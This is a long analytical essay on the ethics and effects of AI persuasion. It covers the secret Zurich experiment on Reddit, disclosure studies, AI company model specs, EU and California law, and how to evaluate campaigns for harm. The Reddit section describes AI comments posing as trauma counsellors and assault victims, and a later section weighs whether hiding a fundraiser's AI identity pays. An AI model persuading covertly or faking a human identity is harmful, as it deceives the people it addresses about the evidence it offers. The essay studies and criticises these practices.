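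These claims matter because readers treat them as evidence. Suppose a woman posts that most victims of assault should report it to the police, and a commenter replies that he reported his own assault and regretted it. She has reason to take his experience seriously and may also feel it would be unkind to argue. If no such person exists, the comment is manipulative because it misleads her about the evidence, even if its other arguments are sound and the researchers' purpose is good.

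The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. A delta shows that someone said a comment had changed their mind, but not whether the change lasted or how much of the AI's success depended on invented experience.

### The justification and the response

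The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told the subreddit on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence. They apologised for breaking the subreddit's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible". They considered the setting ethical because the users had asked for arguments against their views. They also said they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

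Reading each comment for harmful content would not have solved the main problem, because a comment can give harmless advice while falsely claiming to come from a trauma counsellor. A better defence is that the users had invited debate, although they had invited it from other people, under rules that excluded AI.

The researchers were right that telling users which comments came from an AI would have changed the experiment, but they had other options. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the subreddit's debates. This involved no unsuspecting users, though it could not show how people would react in a live discussion. A Retraction Watch reader suggested asking members in advance whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research. The reader expected them to refuse, but that was not a good reason to avoid asking.

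Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and pointed out that they had often helped researchers who asked first. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, described it as one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

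The university at first defended the project. Its ethics commission had formally warned the lead researcher, but it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Within days, the university changed its position and told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the research had been done (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*). Reddit was considering legal action.

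The lasting damage may be to the subreddit. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people there would still trust they weren't arguing with bots and, if not, whether the community could serve its purpose. In the comments under the Retraction Watch article, one reader said they would become impossible to persuade online if AI comments were widespread. Another thought the trust had been misplaced to begin with.

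This would be a side effect rather than a backfire, because the comments may well have changed minds as intended. Nobody seems to have measured it. Doing so would require estimating whether members posted less or awarded fewer deltas after the announcement than they otherwise would have.

Because the first team asked permission, it lost 51 of the 58 subreddits and 88% of the users it invited. The Zurich team avoided those losses by not asking, but its university gave up publishing the results.

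### What people think of the sender

Angry comments show that some people object to an AI persuader, but not how many. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, measured how common the objection is among 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK.

Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on it and wanted to talk to them. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether its representative was a human or an AI chatbot. Participants rated the approach on scales from 1 to 7.

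The table shows how many points each feature added or subtracted. The researchers use "persuasion penalty" for the harm from wanting to persuade and "AI penalty" for the harm from using a chatbot.

| Rating | Persuading, not informing: US | UK | Chatbot, not human: US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
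| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

The two penalties seem to have different causes. Persuasive intent mainly made people feel their freedom was threatened, as one would expect from reactance. The chatbot had a much smaller effect on that feeling, but people thought it was the wrong way to run a campaign.

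Using a chatbot worsened people's view of the organisation by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries. The effect was similar in size to the immediate rise in vaccination intentions from the HPV chatbots in Sehgal and colleagues' trial. The subjects are too different for a close comparison, but the loss of goodwill is not trivial.

A campaign might not notice this loss, because people were about as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human. The number of conversations would look normal while opinions of the organisation got worse. Willingness was low for both, however, averaging below the midpoint of the scale in almost every group.

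Combining AI with persuasion was no worse than the two penalties added together, contrary to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's prediction. The US data showed no significant interaction. In the UK, the penalties partly overlapped on four of the six ratings. For example, their estimates imply that using a chatbot worsened British people's view of the organisation by about 0.63 points if the campaign wanted to inform them, but by only about 0.33 if it wanted to persuade them. The persuasive chatbot still did worst overall, about 0.88 points below a human who only wanted to inform.

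This matters for organisations that expect people to accept a chatbot as long as it only informs them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes US campaigns using AI texts to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. The British results suggest that using AI to hear from voters could lose more goodwill than using it to persuade them, when each is compared with a human doing the same job.

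The penalties were larger among people who saw AI as risky. In the UK, people who tend to avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to a chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward.

The experiment tested descriptions of political outreach, not real conversations, and did not cover charities or health services. Every campaign also opposed the participant on something they cared about. A parent who asks a clinic's chatbot about a vaccine has started the conversation and may already trust the clinic, so the persuasion penalty could be much smaller. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the AI penalty to carry over better because it depends less on how strongly people feel about the issue. However, the study does not show whether that penalty would apply to a children's charity.

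### Easier to dislike than to resist

People can disapprove of an AI persuader and still be swayed by it. Tomaino's participants were easier to persuade when they believed their partner was an AI. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI's position was fixed in advance or that an AI could not really hold an opinion.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political view when they thought it came from an AI. They were also more willing to share the arguments and felt less hostile towards the other side.

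These findings are compatible with the AI penalty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people to judge a campaign that planned to use a chatbot, while the other researchers measured how people responded to an argument. A voter may disapprove of a party for using a chatbot and still find the chatbot's argument about housing costs reasonable.

### Does honesty cost donations?

A charity can avoid a scandal like Zurich's by saying at the start that its fundraiser is an AI, but it may then raise less money. In 2020, Weiyan Shi and colleagues tested a chatbot that asked people to donate, telling some of them it was a chatbot and hiding this from others. Shi (2025) reports in *Persuasion for Social Good* that people were more likely to give when they thought they were talking to a human. Among those who knew it was a chatbot, a more competent one did better.

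Conversation quality may explain part of the difference. People whose chats went smoothly would be more likely both to mistake the chatbot for a human and to donate. But if believing they were talking to a human made people donate more, charities have a financial reason to deceive their donors.

Even financially, deception pays only if the risk of discovery is low enough. Suppose a charity's chatbot raises £100,000 a year if it discloses that it is an AI and £110,000 if it does not. If a scandal would cost the charity £200,000 in donations, a 5% chance of discovery each year would, on average, cancel the £10,000 gain. These figures are invented, and no experiment has measured how much money a charity loses when it is found out.

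Newer studies suggest that disclosure does less harm than it did in the 2020 experiment, though none repeats that experiment with a current model. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans that compared policy messages labelled as AI-generated with messages labelled as the work of a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no difference to how persuasive the messages were. Chicago Booth's report on charity appeals suggests that open labelling may even help.

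In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and had them decide how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers told people truthfully whether their adviser was an AI or a human.

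People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (an effect size of 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (0.91), but they did not donate more. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the AI may also have slightly reduced giving.

Nobody had told this AI to raise money, so the result does not mean that an openly labelled AI fundraiser would fail. The AI mostly went along with what people already wanted, affirming the person's choice in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested in conversations averaged about £37. So a high trustworthiness rating may partly mean that people liked being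 agreed with.

Maier and colleagues also found a problem for human fundraisers. Everyone who talked to the AI believed it was an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a human believed they were talking to a human. Participants in an online study may be unusually suspicious. Still, if secret chatbots make people doubt everyone they meet online, they will harm charities that use only human staff too.

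### Covert and open persuasion

A deployer can hide that its persuader is an AI or that the AI is trying to persuade. The Zurich researchers hid their use of AI from users, who expected arguments from other people. In the eight-week experiment by Kalla and colleagues, participants knew they were using a chatbot but not that it would argue against their view on an economic policy.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by only 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single open conversation. Each covert argument was not necessarily weaker, because the hidden persuader could argue only when the policy came up naturally, which may have been rare for people who mainly use a chatbot for recipes and emails. A real deployer would face the same difficulty, since users would soon notice if a chatbot kept returning to one policy. The effect of the open conversation may also fade, as it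 did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

Costello and colleagues found no clear loss of effect when they told people that DebunkBot would try to change their minds, so disclosing a chatbot's purpose seems to weaken it little. But Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results suggest that an organisation can still lose some goodwill by openly trying to persuade people. A health department could often avoid that loss by having its chatbot inform people instead, which worked about as well for DebunkBot. The department might still face the AI penalty, but it would have no hidden purpose for anyone to discover.

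## Who chooses the causes

A health department can be completely open about its chatbot and still owe people an explanation of why it may promote a particular cause to them. The need for an explanation may be less obvious for a cancer vaccine than for giving up meat or changing the voting system, but the same model could be used to promote all three, and somebody has to decide which of these causes is good enough.

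A common objection to such persuasion is that it is paternalistic, meaning that the persuader claims to know better and interferes with people's choices for their own good. Persuasion interferes less than a ban, since people can still refuse. But the philosopher George Tsai argued in 2014 that even offering good reasons can be paternalistic if the persuader doubts that the other person could find or weigh those reasons herself and intrudes on a decision that is hers. If a mother has read about the HPV vaccine and declined it for her child, a chatbot that raises it again at every visit may be treating her as unable to decide, even if everything it tells her is true.

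### Elected governments

An elected government has a strong claim to choose causes because voters can remove it. For the US anti-drug campaign, Congress authorised the adverts, had its auditors check the evaluation and could cut the budget. Charities and AI companies don't answer to the public in this way.

American law also limits how federal agencies persuade. Since 1951, Congress's spending bills have regularly forbidden agencies to spend money on "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. GAO treats hiding the government's role as a breach. In January 2005, it found that the drug policy office had broken the rule in the anti-drug campaign. The office had given television stations ready-made news reports, narrated by someone who sounded like a journalist, without disclosing to viewers that the government had made them. In 2015, GAO found that the Environmental Protection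 Agency had also broken the rule by writing a message that supporters' social media accounts posted without identifying the agency as the author.

The rule still lets agencies argue openly. A federal chatbot could probably promote the HPV vaccine under its agency's name, but not while posing as a worried mother.

The limits are weaker abroad. In June 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had run a secret campaign during the Covid-19 pandemic to discredit China's Sinovac vaccine in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 fake Twitter accounts that posed as Filipinos and attacked the quality of Chinese vaccines, masks and test kits. The military later targeted Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East with the claim that the vaccine might contain pork gelatin and so be forbidden to them. American diplomats in the region had objected, but the campaign ran until mid-2021. A separate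 law against US military propaganda covers only propaganda within the United States.

The campaign used fake accounts rather than chatbots, and nobody has measured whether it lowered vaccination. But it shows the weakness in the case for letting governments choose the causes. The officials presumably believed that countering Chinese influence was good for their country. American voters could not object to a campaign they didn't know about, and Filipinos had no vote in American elections. Winning an election therefore gives a government little authority to pursue causes in secret, and less to persuade people in other countries.

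### Charities and researchers

A charity can argue for its cause without a mandate from the public, and this freedom matters most for causes a government dislikes. The charity answers to its trustees and donors, and often to a regulator, but none of them represents the people its chatbot talks to.

Researchers can end up choosing causes almost by accident. In the British petition experiments, the researchers selected eight real petitions, and their AI collected real signatures for the organisations behind them. Ethics committees check whether a study treats its participants fairly, which is a separate question from whether researchers should add signatures to one side of a political argument.

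Those experiments collected few signatures, but the method would be easy to scale up. The UK Parliament considers petitions on its website for debate once they have 100,000 signatures. If AI raised signing there by 19.7 percentage points, as it did in the second experiment, about 510,000 conversations would produce 100,000 extra signatures. The typical canvasser in the Save the Children test had held about 10,000 conversations, so it would take about 50 such canvassers to match that total. A charity using AI would no longer need the canvassers, though it might still struggle to find half a million people willing to talk.

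### What AI companies allow

The deployer sets a chatbot's goal, but only from among those the model's developer allows. When Costello and colleagues instructed several models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had promoted them readily. Few people will regret the refusal, but it shows that a change at one company can determine which arguments its customers can get.

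OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The five values behind it are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). By default, a model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely to please them.

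OpenAI also warns its models against deciding what is good for people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as writing that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out something the user has overlooked, for example that she might regret sending an angry email. It should not treat its guess about what she would eventually choose as a choice she has already made.

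In *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It says it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom, and does not want models to use the company's moral views to decide which instructions to obey.

Under these rules, a model should not decide by itself to steer everyone towards vegetarian food, however good the cause. But a charity can build a chatbot on the model and tell it to do that. The charity then counts as a developer, and developers' instructions outrank users', so the charity's instruction would normally prevail even if a user asked for a balanced answer.

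In the 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI pledged not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz reports that these top-level principles have not changed since. They would rule out a chatbot that frightens donors with invented emergencies, but not obviously an honest, one-sided argument for a cause, so the deployer still chooses the cause.

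One of OpenAI's reasons for giving developers this freedom does not fit persuasion very well. In the 2025 version, OpenAI expected competition to punish developers who restrict their users too much. That may work for shops, since a customer who dislikes one shop's chatbot can go to another. But a parent does not pay for a health department's chatbot, has no rival department to turn to and may never notice that the chatbot leaves out one side. OpenAI also limited its promise of transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour to its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encouraged other developers to do the same but did not require it.

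Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026) reports that the new version adds guidance on what models remember about their users. Under this guidance, models should make their assumptions about a user visible and easy to change, so that personalisation does not become hidden steering. For example, a vaccine chatbot might remember that a woman's aunt died of cancer. If it used that to choose its arguments, she should be able to see this and stop it.

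In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its own document, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only through legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, Anthropic takes that as a sign that something has gone wrong. On divisive political and moral questions, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, who has to serve people on every side. By default, Claude should offer balanced information and not volunteer its own opinions, but it should state plainly what the evidence clearly shows.

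Anthropic lets deployers adjust many of Claude's defaults, but they cannot have Claude manipulate users against their own interests or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

Both companies therefore protect people mainly from a model that chooses its own causes. This is a real danger because one model talks to millions of people. But in the cases of AI persuasion described earlier, people chose the cause and assigned it to the model, and both documents allow them broad freedom to do so.

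It is also uncertain how well the models follow the rules. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases. A charity that wants a one-sided argument for a decent cause is one such case. OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new version, which is better than not asking, but the company alone decides what to do with the answers.

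### The people being persuaded

People can also choose the cause themselves. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), describes an example from OpenAI's revised Model Spec. A user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. Simply ordering the cake would ignore her earlier request, while flatly refusing would give that request too much weight. OpenAI prefers that the model ask whether she is making a deliberate exception or would like to wait a little before deciding.

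A chatbot that nags a smoker to quit is much easier to defend if she has asked it to, because the persuasion then serves a goal she set, and she can drop it whenever she likes. OpenAI tells its models not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

Many of the people a deployer most wants to reach will not ask to be persuaded, and most of the Reddit users invited to discuss their toxic comments never agreed to do so. Even people who do agree may not know what they are agreeing to. In the HPV trial, for example, the researchers described a chatbot meant to persuade as neutral.

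### A few suppliers of arguments

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, a draft paper, the philosopher Robin McKenna worries about what happens when a few organisations can choose causes for a whole society, not just for one chatbot. He thinks a small number of powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", his term for the arguments available to the public.

McKenna argues that most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides. Nobody can think of them all, so people rely on newspapers, universities, campaigners and friends to supply them. Producing and spreading an argument used to take time and effort, which limited how much any one group could contribute. AI removes most of that limit because it can produce huge numbers of arguments within minutes. But only a few companies have the money, skills and equipment to build the leading models. McKenna concludes that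 those companies could come to determine which arguments people encounter, even if they mean well and argue only for conclusions they believe.

In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) expected persuasive power to shift towards those with AI expertise, money and personal data. They also feared that automated accounts would make some views look more popular than they are. A well-funded campaign might use such accounts to change people's sense of what others believe without saying anything false about its cause.

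AI models will argue for almost anything, as long as the companies that make them allow it. McKenna compares them to the sophists, the teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece who would build a case for whoever paid. If a health department can generate arguments for a vaccine, its opponents can generate arguments against it just as easily, and the public may end up hearing more from both sides than before. But if a popular model refuses to argue against some policy, every organisation that relies on it loses that help at once. An organisation can avoid this by running an openly available model on its own computers, though a small campaign group may not have the skill or money.

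Tadepalli's and Simon's point about attention is another reply. More arguments do not bring proportionally more readers, so a company cannot dominate public debate merely by producing text. This reply works well against a flood of unread messages but less well for chatbots people already consult, because the company does not have to compete for their attention.

McKenna doubts that AI will ever be much more persuasive than people, because people are good at noticing when someone does not have their interests at heart. He drew on studies in which AI was roughly as persuasive as humans. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI is more persuasive in text than champion debaters and professional canvassers. McKenna's argument concerns who controls the supply, so it does not depend on how AI compares with people, but the newer results make it more pressing.

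There is little direct evidence that AI has narrowed the range of arguments people hear. The closest is a finding that petitions on Change.org became more alike after the site introduced its writing tool, but this concerns how people worded their petitions more than which causes they chose. McKenna has identified a plausible risk, but nobody has yet shown how large it is.

McKenna finds two other arguments against persuasive AI less convincing. One is that it is irrational to let an AI change your mind. McKenna answers that if the AI offers good reasons, accepting them is just responding to evidence, and that humans also lie and make mistakes. The other draws on John Stuart Mill's view that a person who knows only her own side of a question hardly understands even that. If people left all arguing to AI, they might lose the skill. McKenna thinks this is a bit alarmist, because it is unclear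 why people would stop arguing for themselves. The concern is reasonable on a small scale, though. If a chatbot has given a parent only the case for a vaccine, she may be unable to answer a neighbour who argues against it.

### Four positions on three causes

People who think about these problems could settle on any of four rules. The table shows what each rule would allow for HPV vaccination, eating less meat and a petition to change the voting system.

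| Rule | HPV vaccination | Eating less meat | Voting petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade wherever the claims are true and the benefit is clear | Allowed | Allowed for some claims | Not allowed, because people dispute the benefit |
| Persuade only with the person's consent | Allowed if the parent agrees | Allowed if the person agrees | Allowed if the person agrees |
| Persuade only with public authorisation | Allowed where the government recommends the vaccine | Allowed in few places | Allowed only if the government approves the petition |
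| Never persuade on contested values | Mostly allowed | Facts only | Facts only |

One possible rule is that an AI system may persuade people when its claims are true and the benefit is clear. The best argument for this rule is that silence also does harm. A girl whose parents never hear a good answer to their worries about the HPV vaccine may go unvaccinated and develop cervical cancer decades later. Her parents will hear false claims about the vaccine whether or not the health department has a chatbot. If the chatbot makes only true claims, the parents will know more after talking to it.

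The problem with this rule is that the persuader decides whether its own cause qualifies. In McKenna's example of a vaccine chatbot, people who distrust the vaccine will also deny that the chatbot's claims are true or that the benefit is clear, so the rule cannot settle their dispute with the health department and may only give them something new to fight about. The rule can still be useful, since some disputes have a well-supported answer whatever people think of it, but someone other than the deployer needs to judge whether a cause qualifies.

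A good cause also doesn't guarantee a good campaign. Avoiding drugs has clear benefits for teenagers, but the anti-drug adverts did no detectable good.

On meat, the rule allows less than its supporters might hope. Producing beef causes far more greenhouse gas emissions than producing beans, and a chatbot may tell people so. But whether a particular family should eat less beef also depends on its health, budget and traditions, and on how much it thinks animals matter.

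If an AI tries to persuade only people who have agreed to hear the case for a cause, nobody has to decide whether the cause is good. The same rule therefore applies to vaccination, meat and voting reform. It also answers most of the complaint about paternalism, since people have chosen to listen. Meaningful consent requires them to know that they are talking to an AI, what it will try to persuade them of, and on whose behalf. The DebunkBot results suggest that a deployer may lose little by telling them.

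Critics can reply that the person asked to consent is often not the one with the most at stake. A mother may refuse to discuss a vaccine that would protect her daughter. Animals cannot consent, and a new voting system would affect millions of people who never saw the petition. These are strong reasons to care about the outcome, but weaker reasons to push an argument on someone who has declined to hear it, particularly since such people may be the most likely to resent it. A health department can still put up posters, and a doctor can still raise the subject at an appointment.

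**Public authorisation.** Persuading millions of people is a form of power, and in a democracy the public should be able to see such power and take it away. Authorisation can also bring money for evaluation and auditors who will publish unfavourable results. It works fairly well for vaccination, because health authorities already recommend vaccines through a public process. It would allow little persuasion to eat less meat, because most governments have been much more cautious than Denmark, which published a national plan to promote plant-based food in 2023.

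The rule fails badly for the petition, because people sign petitions to make a government do something it has not chosen to do. If a government could decide which petitions an AI may promote, it could favour its supporters and silence its critics. Requiring authorisation is sensible for public bodies, which spend public money, but dangerous for everyone else.

The last rule assumes that nobody is an expert on how much a pig's suffering matters compared with the pleasure of eating bacon. An AI can supply facts about pigs, but if it also tells people how to weigh them, it replaces their values with its deployer's. One person doing this in a pub has little effect, but a model doing it in millions of conversations could move a whole country's values in the same direction.

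But it is hard to say which values are contested. Some parents object to the HPV vaccine because they associate it with sex, so even the values behind vaccination are sometimes contested. Anyone could stop an AI from promoting a cause by disputing it loudly enough. The rule also favours whatever people already do. In the eighteenth century, it would have barred the campaign against slavery from using such a tool, because the campaign's opponents disputed its values as well as its factual claims.

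Consent to a stated purpose is the most workable of the four as a general rule for chatbots. Consent does not make false claims acceptable, so the deployer also has to be truthful. A public body should have public authorisation as well. The case for staying out of contested values is strongest for a company's general-purpose chatbot, because people consult it on all kinds of subjects without having agreed to hear about any cause.

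### What the law covers

Burtell and Woodside considered bans, labels for AI, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that none would be completely effective. Two existing laws support this conclusion.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if these materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban, with the same harm threshold, protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide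 turnover, whichever is higher.

A good cause alone does not exempt a system from the ban, which can apply to a system's effects as well as its aims. In practice, most well-meant persuasion falls below the threshold of significant harm. Suppose a charity's chatbot leads a woman step by step into giving €10 she would rather have kept. Losing €10 is hardly significant harm. If the chatbot did the same to 10,000 people, the charity would raise €100,000 by doubtful means, but to apply the ban, a regulator would have to argue that the small losses added up to significant harm to the group.

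Tessa's advice, by contrast, could have done serious harm. But the ban would probably not have covered it even in Europe, since nobody seems to have designed the chatbot to manipulate or deceive.

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A health department that checks an AI-written leaflet and takes responsibility for it therefore does not need to label it. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of older systems more time to add these marks, but did not propose delaying the chatbot notice.

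California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote in an election. Clearly disclosing that it is a bot is enough to comply. A company that sells plant-based burgers could break this law by having a bot pose as a satisfied customer. A charity probably wouldn't break it by having a bot pose as a former meat-eater and recommend lentils, because the charity is selling nothing. The secret comments on r/changemyview mostly fall outside the law for the same reason.

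The table applies both laws to three invented chatbots, and assumes that each is available in Europe and California.

| Chatbot | EU ban on manipulation | EU notice requirement | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health department's chatbot says it is an AI and calls itself neutral, but argues for the HPV vaccine | Probably not broken, as significant harm is unlikely | Met | Not broken |
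| A charity's chatbot poses as a human volunteer and urges people to eat less meat | Probably not broken, unless it is likely to make someone ill | Broken | Probably not broken, as there is no sale or vote |
| A campaign's chatbot says it is an AI and uses escalating commitment to collect signatures | Probably not broken, as significant harm is hard to show | Met | Probably not broken, as signing a petition is not voting in an election |

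Other rules, such as those on charity fundraising and political advertising, may still apply to some of these chatbots.

A deployer can comply with both laws without telling people that it wants to persuade them, because the notice requirement covers the use of a chatbot but not its purpose. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's participants found the intent to persuade more threatening than the use of a chatbot.

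## What to test before an AI persuades at scale

A campaign can backfire even if its deployer chooses a good cause, asks for consent and obeys the law. The history of Scared Straight, an American crime prevention programme, shows that support from everyone involved is weak evidence that a campaign won't backfire.

In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began meeting teenagers who had broken the law or seemed likely to. The inmates confronted them aggressively and told stories of rape and murder in prison, often exaggerated, hoping fear would keep the teenagers out of trouble. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents stayed law-abiding for three months after their visit, and more than 30 jurisdictions across the US copied the program. It gave prisoners a chance to do some good and was cheap, at less than a dollar per teenager by one estimate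 for Maryland.

*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine trials of prison visits, involving 946 young people. In the seven trials that reported how many participants offended afterwards, a visit multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). At that ratio, if 30 out of 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42 would with one.

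In several places, the programme looked successful by other measures.

| Programme | Why it looked successful | Visited a prison | Did not visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 16 of 17 delinquents in the film stayed out of trouble | 41% committed new offences | 11% |
| Illinois | Participants, parents and teachers unanimously supported it in surveys | 17% had new contact with the police | 12% |
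| California | Participants had better attitudes on all eight measures | 81% were arrested | 67% |

Of these three differences, only New Jersey's is statistically significant by itself, and in that trial three of the 11 agencies that referred teenagers did not assign them correctly. But when Petrosino and colleagues excluded that trial, the remaining trials together still showed harm (odds ratio 1.47, interval 1.03 to 2.11).

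The film's 94% success rate over three months is about what one would expect without any programme. In the New Jersey trial, 89% of the teenagers who did not visit the prison had no recorded offence for six months.

After seeing its results, California ended the evaluation and kept the programme. Arnold Shapiro, who produced the documentary and a later television series on the same theme, objects that all the trials date from 1992 or earlier and that the visits have changed since. Nobody has run a trial of the newer version. But the harm did not shrink over the years the trials covered, so the organisers of a new version need to show that theirs is different.

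Making the visits gentler might not be enough, even though harsh confrontation is the obvious explanation for the harm. In a Michigan trial with one of the worst results, boys toured a reformatory and apparently nobody lectured them. Afterwards, 43% of them reoffended, compared with 17% of the control group. The researchers who ran the trials did not collect the evidence that could have explained why.

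### Writing down how a campaign could do harm

The Young People's Development Programme in England gave teenagers aged 13 to 15 extra lessons, sport, arts and mentoring to reduce pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. After adjusting for other differences, evaluators found nearly four times as many pregnancies among girls on the programme as among girls in similar areas without it. The figure is uncertain because the areas were not randomly chosen and many teenagers dropped out of the study, but the evaluators concluded that the programme was probably harmful.

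They later suspected that some schools had sent pupils to the programme in place of ordinary lessons, and that this made the pupils feel labelled as troublemakers. But they had not thought of this beforehand, so they had not collected the data to test it.

Programme designers often draw a "logic model", a diagram of the steps by which a programme should do good. Some public health researchers recommend also drawing a "dark logic model" of the steps by which it could do harm. To find those steps, they suggest thinking through how staff and users will respond to the programme's rules and targets, comparing the programme with similar ones that worked and similar ones that did damage, and asking people who know the place and the audience.

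Suppose a health department plans to put an HPV vaccine chatbot on its website. Part of its dark logic model might look like this:

| How harm could arise | What to record |
|---|---|
| Managers have a target for the number of conversations, so they remove the existing vaccine page | Vaccinations among visitors who randomly get the old page |
| Visitors with another question leave when the chatbot raises the vaccine | How many leave before getting an answer |
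| Parents who argued with the chatbot start to avoid the clinic | Their children's other vaccinations over the next year |
| A mother describes her daughter's symptoms and the chatbot changes the subject to prevention | Staff review of every conversation that mentions pain, bleeding or fever |

The department has to do this before the trial starts, because it cannot later ask parents how they felt about the clinic a year ago. Evaluators seldom plan this carefully. Of 43 British public health evaluations that received funding between 2010 and early 2014, 14 did not mention harm in their plans, and only one included a plan to study how harm might come about.

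No list of tests will catch every harm. Stratil (2024) gives the example of wells in Bangladesh, which reduced deaths from diarrhoea by giving people an alternative to dirty surface water but exposed an estimated 40 million of them to harmful levels of arsenic. Counting only cases of diarrhoea would have made the wells look like a success. A chatbot's deployer should therefore have people read a random sample of conversations without a checklist, as well as those its model flags as risky.

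### Trying many messages at once

Researchers can run a tournament, which compares many messages in the same experiment, to find out whether any of them is better or safer than the one the deployer favours. Testing only the favoured message will not show this.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They chose the 11 from 36 that other researchers had proposed. Each participant received one of them or, in the control group, read a passage from a literary text. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

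Of the 11 interventions tested, making climate change feel closer in time and place increased belief in it the most, by 2.3 points out of 100. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future increased policy support the most, by 2.6 points. A gloomy message about the consequences of climate change increased sharing the most, by 12.1%. But all three appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, and none of the 11 increased it. A campaign that chose its message by its effect on belief, policy support or sharing would therefore have chosen one that appeared to reduce tree planting.

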